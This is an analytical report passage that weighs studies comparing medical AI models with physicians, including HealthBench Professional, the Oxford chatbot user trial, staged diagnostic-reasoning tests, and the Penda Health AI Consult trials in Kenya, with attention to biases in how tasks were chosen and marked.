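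The choice of cases probably favored the physicians over the models. OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidate conversations. About a third came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. If "hardest" means hardest for models, the physicians had an advantage, because nobody selected for questions that physicians get wrong. The AI's lead might then be larger on ordinary questions. If those conversations were hard for everyone, the selection would lower all the scores and could widen or narrow the gap.

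The marking may have favoured the models. Physicians wrote and reviewed the criteria for each task, but a model applies them to the replies. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the length of a reply can influence automated marking, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. The adjustment should help physicians who write briefly, but they still lose marks for what they omit.

*Cura 1T* (2026) reports that a medical model's starting version, Kimi-K2.6, lost marks mainly by omitting required points rather than by writing anything that earned a penalty. The developers trained it to include such points, and its score in their own tests rose from 50.3 to 63.4. A physician replying to a colleague may leave out the same points because the colleague already knows them. Part of the gap between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians could therefore be a difference in writing habits, as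 in the first GPT-4 trial.

OpenAI's commercial interest would push the result towards its own product. The company designed the test, chose the tasks and released the scores alongside the product they favoured. It could have gained an advantage without dishonesty, for example by choosing tasks similar to those it had built the product to do. OpenAI has published the benchmark, so others can check the models' scores, but they would have to recruit their own physicians to check the physicians' score.

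Even a perfectly fair score would cover only part of a clinician's work. Each task is to write the next reply in a conversation between a clinician and a model, so a clinician has already noticed the problem and decided what to ask. The criteria also mostly reflect published guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects the results of real treatment, used a model to compare 1,135 of the test's criteria with guidelines and found support for about 89% of those that concerned medicine. This suggests that the marks are medically sound, but a reply can follow a guideline and still be wrong for an unusual patient.

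The Decoder gives no score for physicians who used ChatGPT for Clinicians or any other model, so it is unclear whether they would have scored above or below 59.0. OpenAI stresses that the product should support clinicians' judgement rather than replace it, so a score for clinicians using it would have been more relevant than either of the two scores OpenAI released.

### From a written case to a conversation

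A model that answers well when researchers prompt it may do much worse when someone else describes the problem. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, most of them with no medical training. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions. The researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what was wrong and what to do, while the others used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the results.

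| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than those without. Adam Mahdi, a senior researcher on the trial, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

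The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading replies. One participant described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it had started.

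The two columns of the table suggest different bottlenecks. The models alone could name a relevant condition in almost every case, so the loss of about 60 points must have occurred in the exchange between the model and the person. The models alone were right about what to do next only 56.3% of the time, so people who copied their advice perfectly would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Improving the model could therefore have helped more with that decision than improving the conversation.

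These participants were not experts, so the trial doesn't show how much accuracy physicians would lose. Physicians know which symptoms a diagnosis depends on, and those in the GPT-4 trials who typed in only part of a case scored no lower than those who pasted in all of it. The trial also used invented scenarios. Ethan Goh, who led the GPT-4 trials, points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may describe their own health differently. But the result undermines the assumption that a system scoring 95% alone will be 95% accurate for the patients who consult it, because an autonomous AI would have to get its facts from people like these participants.

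### When most of the facts are missing

The Oxford participants had the whole scenario, but doctors usually start with much less. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested how models perform at that stage. The team, at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, presented 29 published cases to 21 models in steps, starting with the patient's symptoms and history and adding examination findings and laboratory results later. At each step the models answered questions that had several correct options.

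According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but the models failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. In a clinic, doctors use that list to decide which tests to order. But the researchers gave the models the next set of facts even when their list was wrong, so a model could reach the right final diagnosis without choosing the tests that led to it.

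The failure rate is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers gave credit only when a model chose every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it fails about 80% of such questions. A doctor who left one unlikely condition off the list would fail too. Rao and colleagues didn't give the questions to any clinicians, so the study can't show that doctors would have done better. They also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered the scores. But the cases are public, and any models that had seen them in training would have scored higher as a result.

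*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) did include doctors and reached almost the opposite conclusion. The study used 79 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each proposed diagnoses from the text of each patient's record at three points in the visit. Two other physicians judged the proposals and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

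| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The figures measure how often the exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, appeared. All three did worst at triage, when they had the least information, which fits Rao's finding that models perform poorly early in a case. But the physicians had more trouble than o1, so its lead over the better physician was largest at triage. Both studies can therefore be right. Models are less reliable when facts are missing, but that doesn't justify preferring a doctor who has only the same text.

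The lead is also small in absolute terms. o1 was right for nine more patients than the first physician at triage and three more at admission. In the version published in Science in April 2026, which covers 76 patients, o1 scored 67% at triage and the physicians scored 55% and 50%, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Two physicians at one hospital can't represent the profession, but the result shows that a model's advantage can persist outside tidy written cases.

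Hospital staff wrote the triage text after meeting the patient, asking questions and taking measurements. The two physicians in the comparison could do none of this, so the test removed their access to the patient instead of giving the AI the same access. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the task was a second opinion on diagnosis, not real-time decision-making or managing a patient. Brodeur and colleagues likewise call the test a proof of concept, because emergency decisions often concern how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them.

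The researchers also gave o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, the written cases from both GPT-4 trials. On the management cases, its median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. After adjustment, it scored 42.5 points higher than those physicians (95% confidence interval 25.2 to 59.8). On the diagnostic cases, it scored 18.6 points higher than physicians using GPT-4, but the interval included zero (−2.0 to 39.3).

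These comparisons are between o1-preview alone and physicians who used GPT-4, an older model, so they don't show that physicians make o1-preview's answers worse. If physicians with o1-preview had come as close to o1-preview's score on the management cases as physicians with GPT-4 came to GPT-4's, they would have scored about twice as high as the physicians with GPT-4. Part of o1-preview's higher score may also come from the grading, since the management rubric tended to reward longer answers and different physicians graded o1-preview's answers.

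The preprint's claim of superhuman ability in every experiment is too strong. In a set of teaching cases, o1-preview did not list a significantly larger share of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage than physicians did. It was also about as good as GPT-4 at estimating the probability of disease before and after a test. The Science version dropped the word "superhuman" from the title.

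### Better decisions and healthier patients

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes their treatment and the new treatment works better. Ranji bases this argument on the history of efforts to improve health care by measuring it. Hospitals have traditionally measured structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Processes are the easiest to measure, but some became official measures of quality despite weak evidence that they help patients. Most evaluations of medical AI measure processes, such as choosing the right test or following a guideline, and many use simulated patients. Ranji wants comparisons in real care that measure outcomes, patients' experience, safety and unintended effects.

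The largest studies of this kind in this report come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree. A team from Penda and OpenAI studied a tool called AI Consult over 39,849 visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The tool uses GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one interrupts the clinician, who has to read it before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

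Independent physicians reviewed notes from the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The drop in diagnostic errors amounts to one fewer in about every 18 visits. But the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

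A later trial at Penda measured outcomes more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high with the AI for each. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

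Ranji cites this trial as a case where the process improved but the outcome didn't. That describes the result fairly, but the trial doesn't show that AI Consult made no difference to patients. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Treatment failures were so rare in both groups that even a useful tool's effect could have been too small for the trial to detect.

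The officers' response to the red alerts may also have limited the benefit. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Officers seem to have relied too little on the AI in real care, even though they didn't have to ask it a question. Some may have had reasons that weren't in the notes, such as what the patient could afford. The review covered only cases where the AI raised a red alert, so it doesn't measure how often the AI missed a serious error.

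Neither Penda study compared clinicians using the AI with the AI alone, so the studies can show whether the AI helps clinicians but not whether the two together do better than the AI alone. The panel's ratings can't replace an AI-alone score, because a sound warning about one part of a patient's plan is not a complete plan.

Related work in the region doesn't fill the gap. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models alone with Kenyan clinicians, but on 507 written cases. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for newborn care that was put into routine use at two Kenyan public health facilities under clinicians' supervision. *Assessing the potential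 utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to use recordings of real consultations between community health workers and patients in Rwanda. A model that works from a recording has to pick out the important facts itself, but it still depends on the questions the health worker asked.

### Newer models and automatic prompts

Supporters of autonomous AI, such as Emanuel and his co-authors in JAMA, can reply that these studies understate what AI can do now. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that the model in the Oxford trial is no longer in use and that current models answer health questions much better, citing the company's internal data. AI Consult still ran on GPT-4o in the 2025 trial. OpenAI reported a score of 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, and three months later, in July 2026, the developers of Cura 1T reported a final score of 66.2, though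 the two companies may not have run the test the same way.

The models in the Oxford trial already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so better medical knowledge alone would not have fixed the problem. A newer model would have to be better at getting the facts from people, for example by asking the person with the "terrible" headache how it began. Newer models may well do this, but tests that use complete written cases can't measure it. Clinics also don't always choose the most capable model. Penda's team found that a quick reply mattered more than the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because it is hard for clinicians to act on advice that arrives after they have told the patient the plan.

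The second reply is that software can do the prompting, as AI Consult does. Its first version waited for clinicians to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, using a fixed prompt that includes a summary of treatment guidelines. In the randomised trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient. Building the system still took a lot of work, including repeated adjustments to stop it raising too many red alerts, but people did that work once for thousands of patients. The point about researchers writing the prompt is therefore the weakest part of the objection to AI-alone scores.

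Gathering the facts is harder to automate, because someone has to do it again for each patient. AI can help by flagging what is missing. In Korom's study, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer history-taking errors, and the tool raised a red alert if they hadn't recorded vital signs such as temperature and pulse. But a person still had to take the measurements. An autonomous system could use nurses or home devices for this. The fair comparison would then be between a doctor using the AI and the AI with a nurse collecting facts for it, rather than between a doctor and an AI with no human help.

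An AI's accuracy, however high, doesn't settle who should compensate a patient or who has to see them again when a treatment fails. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that consumer chatbots have no liability when they are wrong. A law or contract could make the company that supplies an AI pay for its mistakes, so the lack of liability needn't permanently rule out autonomous AI.

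Researchers could begin to make the missing comparison without letting an AI treat anyone. They could give a model the information available at each point in a real visit, record its full plan without showing it to the clinician, and have a panel grade that plan alongside those of clinicians working with and without AI. Agweyu and colleagues intend to release the notes that officers typed, the AI's advice and the patients' outcomes within a year of publication, which would provide much of the material. Such a study could compare the quality of the plans, but it couldn't show how patients would have fared under the AI's plan, because they all received the clinician's treatment.
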